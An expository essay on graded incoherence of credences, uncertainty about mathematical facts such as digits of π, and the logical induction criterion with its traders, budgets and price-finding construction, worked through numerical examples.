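With such a measure, we can check whether a new opinion makes someone more incoherent. Suppose Ana has to set a price for a ticket on "the first or second candidate gets the job". Her credences in those two candidates add up to 1.3, while her credence of 0.2 in the third would give a price of 80 cents. A theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues implies that any price from 80 cents to $1 leaves her degree of incoherence at 1/3, measured against her own possible losses. At 80 cents, the bookmaker can sell her tickets on the first two candidates and buy the new one from her. She is then certain to lose 50 cents, and the most she could lose on each bet taken separately adds up to $1.50. At 70 cents, the same trades make her certain to lose 60 cents out of a possible $1.60, so her degree of incoherence rises to 0.375.

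De Bona and Staffel apply the same idea to learning. The usual Bayesian rule is defined only for people whose credences are coherent, and anyone else is already open to a sure loss whatever they plan to do. But some plans increase that loss. Jane and Clara both have these credences:

- A and B: 0.4
- B but not A: 0.4
- B: 0.9
- not B: 0.1

With each stake limited to $1, a bookmaker can force either Jane or Clara to lose up to 10 cents. Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A if she learns B, and Clara plans to have 0.3. Including Jane's plan leaves the largest forced loss at 10 cents, but including Clara's raises it to about 23 cents. Any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 would leave the loss at 10 cents, because the nearest coherent credences keep 0.9 in B and divide it between the first two possibilities, giving each between 0.4 and 0.5.

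De Bona and Staffel are describing which changes are good, however a person arrives at them, not giving advice that people can follow directly. They also allow exceptions. If Clara discovers that her incoherence comes from a particular mistake, she should correct it, even if that requires more than the smallest possible change.

### The sixth digit of π

Seidenfeld and colleagues developed their approach partly to answer Savage. Someone who offers $4.50 for the ticket on the sixth decimal digit of π, which is worth $2, is incoherent to degree 2.5. If calculation leads them to lower the price to $2.30, the degree falls to 0.3.

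I. J. Good's alternative keeps the reasoner coherent by hiding information. Good imagined a Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the evidence but, on the statistician's instructions, reports only part of it. For example, the Stooge might draw a square inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then pick points in the circle at random. The square covers 2/π of the circle, or about 63.66%. The Stooge would tell the statistician only whether each point landed in a certain region, without revealing that the region is this square.

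As far as the statistician knows, the region could cover any share of the circle, so she can start with a coherent, evenly spread opinion about its size and update it in the ordinary way. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, the Stooge picks 10^16 points, and the statistician becomes more than 99.9% confident that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows that the share is 2/π, can then report that the statistician is at least 99.9% confident that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2.

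Seidenfeld and colleagues are dissatisfied with this because the statistician's coherence depends on ignoring something relevant. If she knew that the region was the square, her only coherent credence in the right digit would be 1, even before the first point was picked. Someone also has to choose a substitute quantity that captures exactly what she has failed to work out about π, and it is unclear how she could specify one. A person working alone would also have no reason to count the points unless they knew how the count was related to π.

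They propose instead to drop the Stooge and accept the incoherence. The person knows that the share is 2/π, but spreads their opinion evenly over all the possible shares and updates by Bayes' rule as if the share were unknown. At first the person would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth 2/π dollars, so their degree of incoherence is about 0.14. If 60 of the first 100 points land in the square, their price rises to about 59.8 cents and the degree falls to about 0.04. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that with probability 1 the degree approaches zero as the number of points grows.

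This answers part of Savage's question, because a calculation can now improve a person's credences without making the person certain. But the theorem guarantees success only in the long run, and this method converges very slowly. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so each further digit takes about a hundred times as many points. Nobody could reach the digit in place 10^100 this way. The approach also doesn't settle how much effort a digit is worth, which was the other part of Savage's question.

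### Is it always better to be closer?

According to *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that more coherent credences are better at their two jobs, guiding action and being accurate. They lead to smaller losses from Dutch books, and some ways of becoming more coherent are certain to improve accuracy.

The word "some" is important. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel 2017) shows that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are different goals, though they are compatible for suitable pairs of measures. The person with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "not A" illustrates this. Inaccuracy in the table is the sum of the squared errors, so lower numbers are better.

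| Credences in A and "not A" | Inaccuracy if A is true | Inaccuracy if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 (at first) | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The credences in the last three rows are all fully coherent, but only the pair 0.55 and 0.45 is more accurate than the original credences whether or not A is true. It is also the nearest coherent pair by squared distance, which matches this measure of inaccuracy. Moving halfway to it, as in the second row, still improves accuracy in both cases and halves the loss that a bookmaker can force. If we instead measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes, all three coherent pairs are equally near, so that distance can't identify the one that is sure to improve accuracy.

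Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, doubts that a smaller forced loss means better guidance for action. Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he has to choose between these two options, and uses his credence in heads to decide:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected value, given the coin's true chances |
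|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Second option | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With credence 0.2 in heads, he picks the second option, which is better. Moving his credences toward 0.5 and 0.5 steadily reduces the loss a bookmaker can force on him, but once his credence in heads rises above 1/3, he switches to the worse option. He should instead raise his credence in tails to 0.8 and leave his credence in heads at 0.2.

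Staffel can accept this verdict, since she recommends moving straight to the nearest coherent credences only when a person has no idea which of their credences is at fault. Konek's criticism is a more serious problem for her explanation of why coherence is valuable. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both be fully coherent, but only the forecaster's credences are a good guide to action. Konek suggests measuring the practical value of credences by how well they would guide a person across many decisions. He proves that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some path toward coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and practical value.

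### Who can calculate the measure?

Every calculation above started from a list of the logically possible worlds. Andrews and Sarkar assume that the logical relations between the statements are known, which is reasonable for them because they construct the statements themselves. A person who is unsure about logic can't assume this. Suppose a student has credence 0.8 in a formula that is either a tautology or a contradiction. The student's degree of incoherence is 0.2 if the formula is a tautology and 0.8 if it is a contradiction, so the student can't calculate the degree without first working out whether the formula is a tautology. If the student's credence is 0.5 instead, the degree of incoherence is 0.5 in either case, so the student knows how incoherent they are but not whether to raise or lower their credence.

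A teacher who knows the answer can calculate a student's degree of incoherence, but nobody can do this for an unsolved problem. Even for ordinary truth tables, the calculation is at least as hard as checking coherence, because credences are coherent exactly when that degree is zero.

We could instead measure incoherence over the worlds that the person hasn't ruled out, as Pettigrew's norm would suggest. The student could then often calculate their own degree of incoherence. But before they start the truth table for Peirce's Law, that degree would be zero whatever their credence in the formula, so this approach wouldn't measure the ignorance of logic that Seidenfeld and colleagues want to measure.

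## What if the bookmaker may use only strategies that can be computed quickly?

If bookmakers may use only strategies that can be computed quickly, a program can post prices for every sentence of arithmetic without letting any bookmaker exploit them without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved this in *Logical Induction*. Under their standard, the prices may be incoherent on any given day, and a bookmaker may win any finite amount. The standard forbids only gains that grow without limit while the bookmaker's risk stays limited.

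Measuring a degree of incoherence requires a list of the logically possible worlds, but logical induction calculates gains and losses over the worlds that published proofs have not yet ruled out.

### Daily prices and published proofs

The reasoner is a program that posts new prices every day. Its price for a sentence φ on day n, written P_n(φ), is a fraction between 0 and 1, and anyone may buy or sell tickets on φ at that price.

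Garrabrant and colleagues have the reasoner write down its prices each day to separate what it has worked out from what it could work out. For example, most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but if they see fifteen ones added together, they have to count them before they can judge whether the sum is even.

The reasoner runs alongside a deductive process, a program that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. The list on day n, D_n, is finite, and the program never removes a sentence from it. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, including the one that gives the digit of π in place 10^100, but the wait may be extremely long.

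A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is open on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Peirce's Law is a tautology, so it is true in every open world from the first day. But these rules don't apply inside a sentence that begins with "some" or "every". In some open worlds, "0 = 0" is true and "some number equals 0" is false, until the deductive process outputs a sentence that connects the two.

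This weak notion of consistency is practical because a program can use truth tables to find which combinations of truth values remain possible for any finite list of sentences. By Church's theorem, no program could do the same for full first-order logic. The reasoner also doesn't need to understand what the sentences mean. It could treat them as numbered tickets and learn from the deductive process only that #92305 or #19666 is true and that #8517 is false.

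Like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, the open worlds become fewer over time. But a public list of proofs rules them out, so nobody has to decide what a particular person has ruled out.

### Traders

The bookmaker's role now belongs to traders. A trader is a rule that produces an order each day, stating how many tickets to buy or sell at the posted prices. The order may depend on the prices of that day and of all earlier days, subject to two restrictions:

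- A program must be able to write down the order for day n in a time that grows only as a power of n, such as n² or n³ steps. Traders can therefore think for longer each day, but not exponentially longer.
- The number of tickets must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a sudden jump in the order.

To meet the second restriction, a trader writes its order as a formula with today's prices as unknowns. It builds the formula from prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing 1 by a number that is at least 1.

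For example, one trader buys whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sells the other, in amounts proportional to the price difference. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60 cents, the trader buys a tenth of a ticket on φ and sells a tenth of a ticket on "not not φ". The payouts cancel in every open world, so the trader gains 1 cent.

Most orders are riskier than this, and their value depends on the world. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys four tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three on "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader pays a net $2.47. Its net worth in a world is the value of its tickets there, minus what it has paid.

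| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the tickets | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | $3 | +$0.53 |
| T | F | $4 | +$1.53 |
| F | T | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| F | F | −$3 | −$5.47 |

All four rows are possible until the deductive process outputs "1 + 1 = 2", so until then the trader might be down $6.47. After that, only the first two rows are possible, and the trader is ahead in both.

### What counts as exploitation

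A trader exploits the reasoner's prices if, counting its net worth on every day and in every world that is open on that day, it could never be down by more than some fixed sum but could be ahead by any amount.

Suppose the reasoner always charges 50 cents for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", a trader buys one every day, and the deductive process publishes this sentence on day 41. After 40 days, the trader has spent $20 and would lose it all in some open worlds. From day 41, every ticket is worth $1 in every open world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The trader's net worth never falls below −$20 and has no upper limit, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

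The floor rules out traders who win only by taking larger and larger risks. Suppose a trader buys ten tickets on a sentence when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with a hundred tickets, and keeps multiplying the number by ten. It profits every time, but while it holds the tickets there may be an open world where they are worthless, so its possible losses grow without limit. This trader doesn't exploit the reasoner, although a more careful one might exploit the same prices.

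A trader can exploit a reasoner's prices without a guaranteed profit if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Suppose the axioms never settle a certain sentence, and the reasoner's price for it is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. A trader who buys one ticket a day never spends more than $1 in total. After 100 days it holds 100 tickets. In one open world they all pay $1, which puts the trader more than $99 ahead. In another, none of them pays, and it loses less than $1.

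Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no trader that obeys the two restrictions exploits them. A logical inductor is a sequence of computable prices that satisfies the criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, presents this as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or disproved.

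### How the criterion differs from a ban on Dutch books

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. The table compares the two.

| | Classical Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who bets | Any bookmaker, even one who knows all of logic | Traders whose orders are quick to compute and vary continuously with prices |
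| Over which worlds | All logically possible worlds | The worlds that published proofs and truth tables leave open that day |
| What the reasoner must avoid | A loss in every world | A trader whose possible gains are unlimited and whose possible losses are not |
| How much loss is allowed | None | Any finite amount |
| Over what time | One set of prices at one time | An endless sequence of days |

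The student with credence 0.8 in Peirce's Law is immediately incoherent on the classical standard. Under the new criterion, a trader can buy a ticket from the student every day and gain 20 cents each time, but the student violates the criterion only by never correcting the price, so even a century at 80 cents is allowed.

Suppose the digit of π in place 10^100 is 4, the reasoner prices a ticket on each possible digit at 10 cents, and a trader happens to have the right answer built in. By the classical standard, the trader already has a Dutch book, but in logical induction the trader's tickets on 4 remain worthless in some open worlds until a proof appears. Even then, the trader can exploit the reasoner only if the reasoner goes on selling the tickets too cheaply forever, which it won't do if it eventually learns the digit.

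The criterion is stricter than the classical rule in one respect. Coherence allows any price for a sentence that the axioms leave open. The person who sells tickets on such a sentence at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on may therefore be coherent every day, but the criterion forbids the sequence of prices as a whole.

Unlike the bookmaker in Dragonevskiy's standard, a trader in logical induction may bet on as many sentences as it has time to write down, and that number can increase every day. But Dragonevskiy's standard applies to prices on a single day, which the logical induction criterion does not constrain.

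### A trader that buys a sentence and its negation

A trader can make money without knowing any mathematics by buying tickets on both φ and "not φ" whenever their prices add up to less than 95 cents. Exactly one of the two is true in every open world, so the pair of tickets always pays $1.

To make the order continuous, the trader starts buying gradually. If the prices add up to s, the number of pairs it buys is

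- 0 if s is at least 0.95
- (0.95 − s)/0.05 if s is between 0.90 and 0.95
- 1 if s is at most 0.90.

On four days it might trade like this:

| Day | Price of φ | Price of "not φ" | Sum | Pairs bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | $0.100 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.4 | $0.028 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 | $0.200 |

After four days the trader is 32.8 cents ahead in every open world, whether or not anyone ever proves or refutes φ. Its net worth has a floor of zero. The order is quick to write down because the same short formula works every day.

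If the two prices add up to 90 cents forever, the trader gains 10 cents a day, which comes to $100 after 1,000 days and grows without limit. If they add up to 94 cents forever, the trader buys only a fifth of a pair each day and gains 1.2 cents, but its total gain still grows without limit. The reasoner violates the criterion in both cases.

Because this trader starts buying gradually, its total gain can stay bounded even if the sum is below 95 cents every day. Suppose the sum is 2.5 cents below 95 cents on the first day, and the shortfall halves every day after that. The trader buys half a pair, then a quarter, then an eighth, so it never buys more than one pair in total and gains less than 8 cents. A second trader avoids this problem by starting to buy at 97 cents and buying a full pair at 92. Whenever the sum is below 95 cents, this trader buys at least 0.4 pairs and gains at least 2 cents.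 A logical inductor's prices can therefore sum to less than 95 cents on only a finite number of days. The same argument, with a trader that sells pairs, applies to sums above $1.05.

### Finding prices that stop one trader

To protect a program from exploitation by traders it has never encountered, the construction starts with the easier problem of stopping one trader on one day. The reasoner sees the trader's order as a formula and then chooses the prices.

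Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, had already solved this problem for a single event. Their bettor announces how many tickets it will buy at each possible price, and the forecaster then picks the price:

- If there is a price at which the bettor buys and sells nothing, choose that price.
- If the bettor would buy at every price, charge $1.
- If the bettor would sell at every price, pay nothing.

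The bettor can't gain in any of these cases, and there are no others, because a continuous order that changes from buying to selling must pass through zero. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how to find the price by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose a trader orders 0.45 − 0.75p tickets at price p, where a negative number means selling. It buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.75, so the right price lies between them. It still sells at the midpoint, 0.625, so the right price is lower, and the search closes in on 0.60.

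With several sentences the problem is harder, because an order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define a rule for adjusting all the prices together. For each sentence in the order,

new price = old price + number of tickets the trader would buy,

with anything above 1 reduced to 1 and anything below 0 raised to 0. Adding a price to a number of tickets is odd, as they admit, but it has the right effect: the price rises if the trader is buying and falls if it is selling.

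If there are k sentences, each list of prices is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps the cube into itself. The rule is continuous because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unmoved. At that point, for each sentence, the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0. None of these can make money in any world.

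The exact prices at such a point may not be fractions, so the program uses a close approximation. It searches through all lists of fractional prices until it finds one where the trader's order for day n would gain at most 1/2^n dollars in any world. Only finitely many sentences appear in the order, so there are finitely many combinations of truth values to check. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

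Nothing in this step uses logic. The $1 limit holds in every world, even those that contradict published proofs. Perdomo and Recht similarly argue that a forecaster can meet many standards of accuracy by correcting past errors, without knowing anything about the future.

But stopping one trader does not make the prices sensible. The trader that buys φ and "not φ" stops once their prices add up to at least 95 cents, so pricing each at $1 would also stop it. The reasoner also has to stop the trader that sells overpriced pairs, and every other trader that meets the two restrictions.

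### Budgets

A bookmaker can easily choose prices that make any given trader lose, but another trader may profit from the same prices. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) gives an example from an ordinary market, where the price rises or falls 10% every day. A trader holds one share on the first day, bets on a fall on the second, and then stops. If the price goes from $100 to $90 and then to $99, the trader loses $10 and then $9. A trader who bet on a fall first and a rise second would have won on both days. No sequence of prices can make everyone lose, because someone who always bets on a rise and someone who always bets on a fall can't both lose on the same day.

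Garrabrant and colleagues therefore merge all the traders into one firm and choose prices that stop the firm. This creates a new problem, because traders within the firm can win money from one another. Suppose the firm has two members:

- Xavier would order 0.8 − p tickets, because he thinks the fair price is 80 cents. The firm carries out half of his order.
- Yolanda would order 0.2 − p tickets, because she thinks the fair price is 20 cents. The firm carries out a quarter of her order.

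Together they order 0.45 − 0.75p tickets, so the reasoner sets the price at 60 cents, where their orders cancel. The firm then buys a tenth of a ticket for Xavier and sells a tenth of a ticket for Yolanda, and breaks even. If the sentence is true, Xavier's account gains 4 cents and Yolanda's loses 4 cents. If Yolanda made the same mistake about a new sentence every day, Xavier could win without limit while the firm broke even.

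Budgets prevent this by limiting how much each trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5. In one open world it has already lost $3, and today's order could lose another $4 there. Only $2 of its budget remains in that world, so the program cuts the whole order in half. The program makes this calculation for every open world and uses the largest cut. Logic enters the construction at this step, because a published proof can rule out the worlds where a trader was losing.

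If a trader's original orders would have used up its budget in some world that was open at the time, the program permanently stops it from trading. This can eliminate a trader that was right. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents needed to risk $20 before the proof appeared, so a $10 budget would have stopped it halfway. The firm therefore employs many copies of every trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The budget never affects copies of this trader that have $21 or more.

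### Combining all the traders

To list every trader, the firm pairs every possible program with every possible time limit of the permitted kind. Each day it runs each program up to its time limit, and if the program hasn't produced a valid order by then, that trader doesn't trade that day. The first trader on the list joins on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on, so the firm runs only finitely many programs each day.

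The firm multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). These weights add up to 1. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day no trader could lose more than a certain amount, so all copies of a trader with budgets above that amount place the same order. The firm can add up their orders in one step.

Each day then proceeds as follows:

1. The deductive process publishes its list of proved sentences.
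2. The firm combines the orders of its traders, with their budgets and weights, into one formula.
3. The reasoner searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing in any world, and posts them.

The reasoner plays against a firm that includes every trader it has to worry about, and it always moves second.

No trader can win without limit. For example, the fifth trader on the list, with a budget of $3, has a weight of 1/2^8, or 1/256. The firm as a whole never gains more than $1. The other traders can't lose more than their budgets, so their weighted losses total at most the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, which is $2. The fifth trader's weighted gain is therefore at most $1 + $2 = $3, and its unweighted gain is at most $3 × 256 = $768.

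The ceiling is higher for traders further down the list, but every copy of every trader has one. Now suppose that some trader did exploit the reasoner. Its possible losses would have a floor, so one of its copies would have a budget large enough never to matter. That copy would gain without limit, which is impossible. (Joining the firm late costs a trader only a finite amount, so this doesn't affect the argument.)

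This result doesn't conflict with the proof that no program can be both coherent and certain of arithmetic, because the prices don't have to be fully coherent on any day.

### A sentence about its own price

The restriction to continuous orders may look like a technical convenience, but without it no prices could satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues show this with a sentence that refers to itself:

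The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents.

Kurt Gödel's methods can be used to write, for every n, a sentence in the language of arithmetic that is true exactly when the reasoner's price for it is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader could buy one ticket on the sentence if the price is below 50 cents, and sell one otherwise. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true, and the trader gains 51 cents. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is false, and the trader keeps the 50 cents it received. Any price the reasoner posts is wrong by at least 50 cents.

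A continuous trader has to change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises. For example, it might buy one ticket at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and buy (0.50 − p)/0.01 tickets at a price of p dollars in between, where a negative number means selling.

| Price | The sentence is | Gain with a sudden switch | Gain with a gradual switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | true | $0.70 | $0.70 |
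| 0.499 | true | $0.501 | $0.05 |
| 0.500 | false | $0.50 | 0 |
| 0.501 | false | $0.501 | $0.05 |
| 0.800 | false | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The reasoner can now charge exactly 50 cents. The sentence is then false and its price is still far from 0, but this trader can't profit from the error.

The trader with the sudden switch could repeat its trick with a new sentence every day, but to limit its risk it would wait for a published proof to settle each bet before making the next. It would gain at least 50 cents each time and never risk more than $1, so it would exploit any reasoner.

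The statistician Philip Dawid had used the same idea against forecasters, with an event that happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues show that their forecasts come so close to 0.5 in this case that no continuous test can detect the error. Forecasts seem to need some randomness to withstand tests that switch suddenly.

Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices. This limit favors the reasoner, since an ordinary bettor can easily tell 49.9 cents from 50. But it weakens most traders very little. The trader that buys φ and "not φ", for example, only had to increase its purchases gradually as their combined price fell.

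The limit on computing time is necessary for a related reason. The reasoner's prices come from a program, so a trader with enough time could run that program to learn the price for day n in advance, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one ticket on the self-referring sentence. A fixed order doesn't depend on the posted price, so it satisfies the continuity rule, and the trader wins at least 50 cents as before. Svozil proves that, similarly, if a program generates the prices in an ordinary market and they change every day, another program can profit every day.

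So for any computable prices, there is a computable trader that can exploit them. For the same reason, a logical inductor must be slower than the traders it guards against. If it could compute its prices for day n in time that grew only as a power of n, one of the permitted traders could compute them too.

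## What does long-run protection from exploitation guarantee, and what does it leave out?

If no quick trader can exploit a program without limit, the program's prices eventually converge to coherent values. It also prices many theorems correctly long before their proofs are available. But there is no bound on how incoherent its prices can be on any particular day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each of the good properties by supposing that the prices lack it, then describing a trader that would exploit those prices. The traders below switch suddenly between buying and selling to keep the arithmetic simple, but each has a gradual version that satisfies the continuity rule.

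### Prices converge, and the limits are coherent

Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one ticket each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per round. The trader never holds more than one ticket, so it is never down by more than 40 cents, and its gains have no limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so its price for each sentence must converge.

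The limit prices are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a ticket every day, gaining about 5 cents each time. Suppose instead that X and Y can't both be true, and that the prices settle at 30 cents for each and 70 cents for "X or Y". Once a proof shows that they are incompatible, a trader can buy a ticket on each of them every day, sell one on "X or Y", and gain about 10 cents each time. Any classical Dutch book against the limit prices would let some trader repeat a similar routine forever.

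If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a sentence, its price converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying tickets for a bounded total cost, as in the example where the price halves every day. The limiting prices also assign positive probability to all the axioms of set theory being true together, although there are infinitely many of them.

One sentence that stays open is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic can't prove if the sentence is true. The reasoner never becomes certain of this sentence, but by day n it becomes confident that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with 10^n symbols or fewer. The same holds for any other computable function in place of 10^n.

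One might also want a reasoner's credence in Goldbach's conjecture to approach 1 as it checks more even numbers and finds that each is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this for every true generalization and also be coherent in the limit. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable, a logical inductor's credence in it would not approach 1.

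### Pricing theorems before the proofs arrive

A simple program can price every theorem correctly in the limit by starting each sentence at $0 and raising its price to $1 only when a proof appears. Unlike that program, a logical inductor also learns to raise prices before proofs appear.

Suppose a computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, though no proof covers all inputs at once. The nth sentence is the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, and the only way to prove it is to run the program on that input, which takes 10^n days. On day 6, the proof of the sixth sentence is about a million days away. Yet a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to $1 as n grows.

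The trader that enforces this watches for a day when a ticket on the newest sentence costs less than 95 cents. It buys one, waits for the proof, collects $1 and repeats. It never has more than one unsettled ticket, so its risk stays below $1. If such days kept occurring forever, it would gain at least 5 cents infinitely often. The waits are enormous, but the criterion doesn't limit how long a trader may take. The result applies to any sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are.

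Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the results of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. Once enough results had turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

The reasoner also learns how sentences are related before it learns which are true. In the example, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input. The three prices for input n on day n eventually add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one ticket on each. If exactly three of every seven sentences in some sequence are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3. This is the closest the theory gets to coherence at a single time, but it holds only from some unknown day onward.

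### Remote digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues choose an extremely fast-growing sequence of positions in the decimal expansion of π, so that no quick program can compute the digits there. The nth sentence states that the digit at the nth position is 7. If no quick program can distinguish these digits from random ones, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 10 cents.

The sentences "look random" if, for every quick rule that picks out infinitely many of them, one tenth of the picked sentences are true in the long run. The rule may use the reasoner's own prices and may pick some sentences only partially. The theorem doesn't prove that π behaves this way, so we have to assume it.

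Suppose the price was below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy at those times, again limiting itself to one unsettled ticket. The rule "buy when the price is below 8 cents" is quick to compute, so about a tenth of the tickets it selects pay. After a thousand tickets, the trader has spent less than $80 and should have collected about $100. If the price was too high infinitely often, another trader could profit by selling.

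This supports the natural answer to Savage's problem, a credence of 0.1 in each possible digit. But the theorem concerns an endless sequence of digits, and Savage asked about a bet on only one. For the digit in place 10^100 alone, the theorem implies only that the price of a ticket on the right answer eventually approaches $1, so the price could be anything on the day someone offers the bet.

Good prices can also look bad for a long time. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group are true if a remote digit assigned to that group is even, and false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but the proportion of true sentences so far swings back and forth forever. Among sentences that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, the proportion of true ones is guaranteed to approach about 80% only if that proportion settles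 down.

### Incoherent prices and slow convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Their example is a logical inductor changed to price every sentence at 0 on day 23. The same holds for a reasoner that does this every day for a million years before it starts following the algorithm.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is incoherent every day. Each day it gives positive prices to only finitely many sentences and prices all the others at 0, including tautologies. Anyone could take free tickets on a sentence and its negation, if the algorithm has reached neither, and be sure of $1. The prices may also conflict in other ways. On day 17, the reasoner might charge 12 cents for "X and Y" and 1 cent for Y. The usual formula would then give a credence of 1,200% in X given Y, so Garrabrant and colleagues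 cap conditional credences at 100%.

Nor can anyone compute how long the reasoner takes to improve. Suppose a program could name, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence X is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of X.
2. Look for a margin, and a day later than the one the program names for it, on which the price of X is further from $1 than the margin.

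If X is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If X is not a theorem, its limit price is below $1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide which sentences follow from the axioms, which no algorithm can do for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

The algorithm's ceiling on each trader's gains may give little protection either. The trader that buys φ and "not φ" whenever they cost 90 cents together can gain at most $6, or 60 days of 10-cent mistakes, if it is first on the firm's list. If it is hundredth, the ceiling is $3 × 2^100, or about 4 × 10^30 dollars.

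Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis and is uncomputable, but resembles many useful methods in statistics. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that their theory puts no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do, and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. The reasoner also can't direct its effort, so someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it concentrate on that question. The theory therefore doesn't help with Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes.

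### Does this answer the original question?

The logical induction criterion doesn't answer the original question of what credences a person should have now, given what they have had time to work out. Any finite record of prices, however foolish, is the beginning of some logical inductor, so nobody can violate the criterion in a finite lifetime. It allows even a student who has finished the truth table for Peirce's Law to keep a credence of 0.8 in the law.

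The criterion specifies which methods of revising prices are good ones if they run forever. The prices such a method produces become classically coherent in the limit, but the reasoner is not required to have coherent prices today.

Abram Demski, who has worked with Garrabrant on these problems, thinks this change is right. Like Hacking, Demski finds a Dutch book convincing only if the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. But when computation takes effort, it is hard to say what counts as knowing more. Suppose you have measured the two shorter sides of a right triangle as 20 and 21 centimeters, and you sell for 50 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the third side is longer than 28 centimeters. A bookmaker who has calculated that the third side is 29 centimeters is sure to win by buying the ticket. We could describe this either as a Dutch book or as a bet made with inside information.

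Demski proposes that we stop looking for a principled line between the two and learn to avoid mistakes in logic the way we learn that the sun rises every morning. Such a theory can't promise that we never accept a Dutch book, but it can limit how much we lose before we learn better. A critic objected that anyone who kept losing to the same bookmaker could infer that the bookmaker knew more, and stop betting. Demski agreed, and saw only one difference when we refuse a bookmaker from the start, which is that we already strongly held the beliefs that led us to refuse. The classical theory assumes that we know all the rules of probability in advance, which is reasonable only for someone with enough computing power to apply them.

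This treats the digit of π and the double-headed coin alike, as Hacking wanted, and it explains why a single loss needn't be a sign of irrationality. But a limit on total losses is worth little if the limit is 4 × 10^30 dollars. Demski also says that we should avoid Dutch books that are easy to compute. That is good advice for the present, but the logical induction criterion doesn't require anyone to follow it now.

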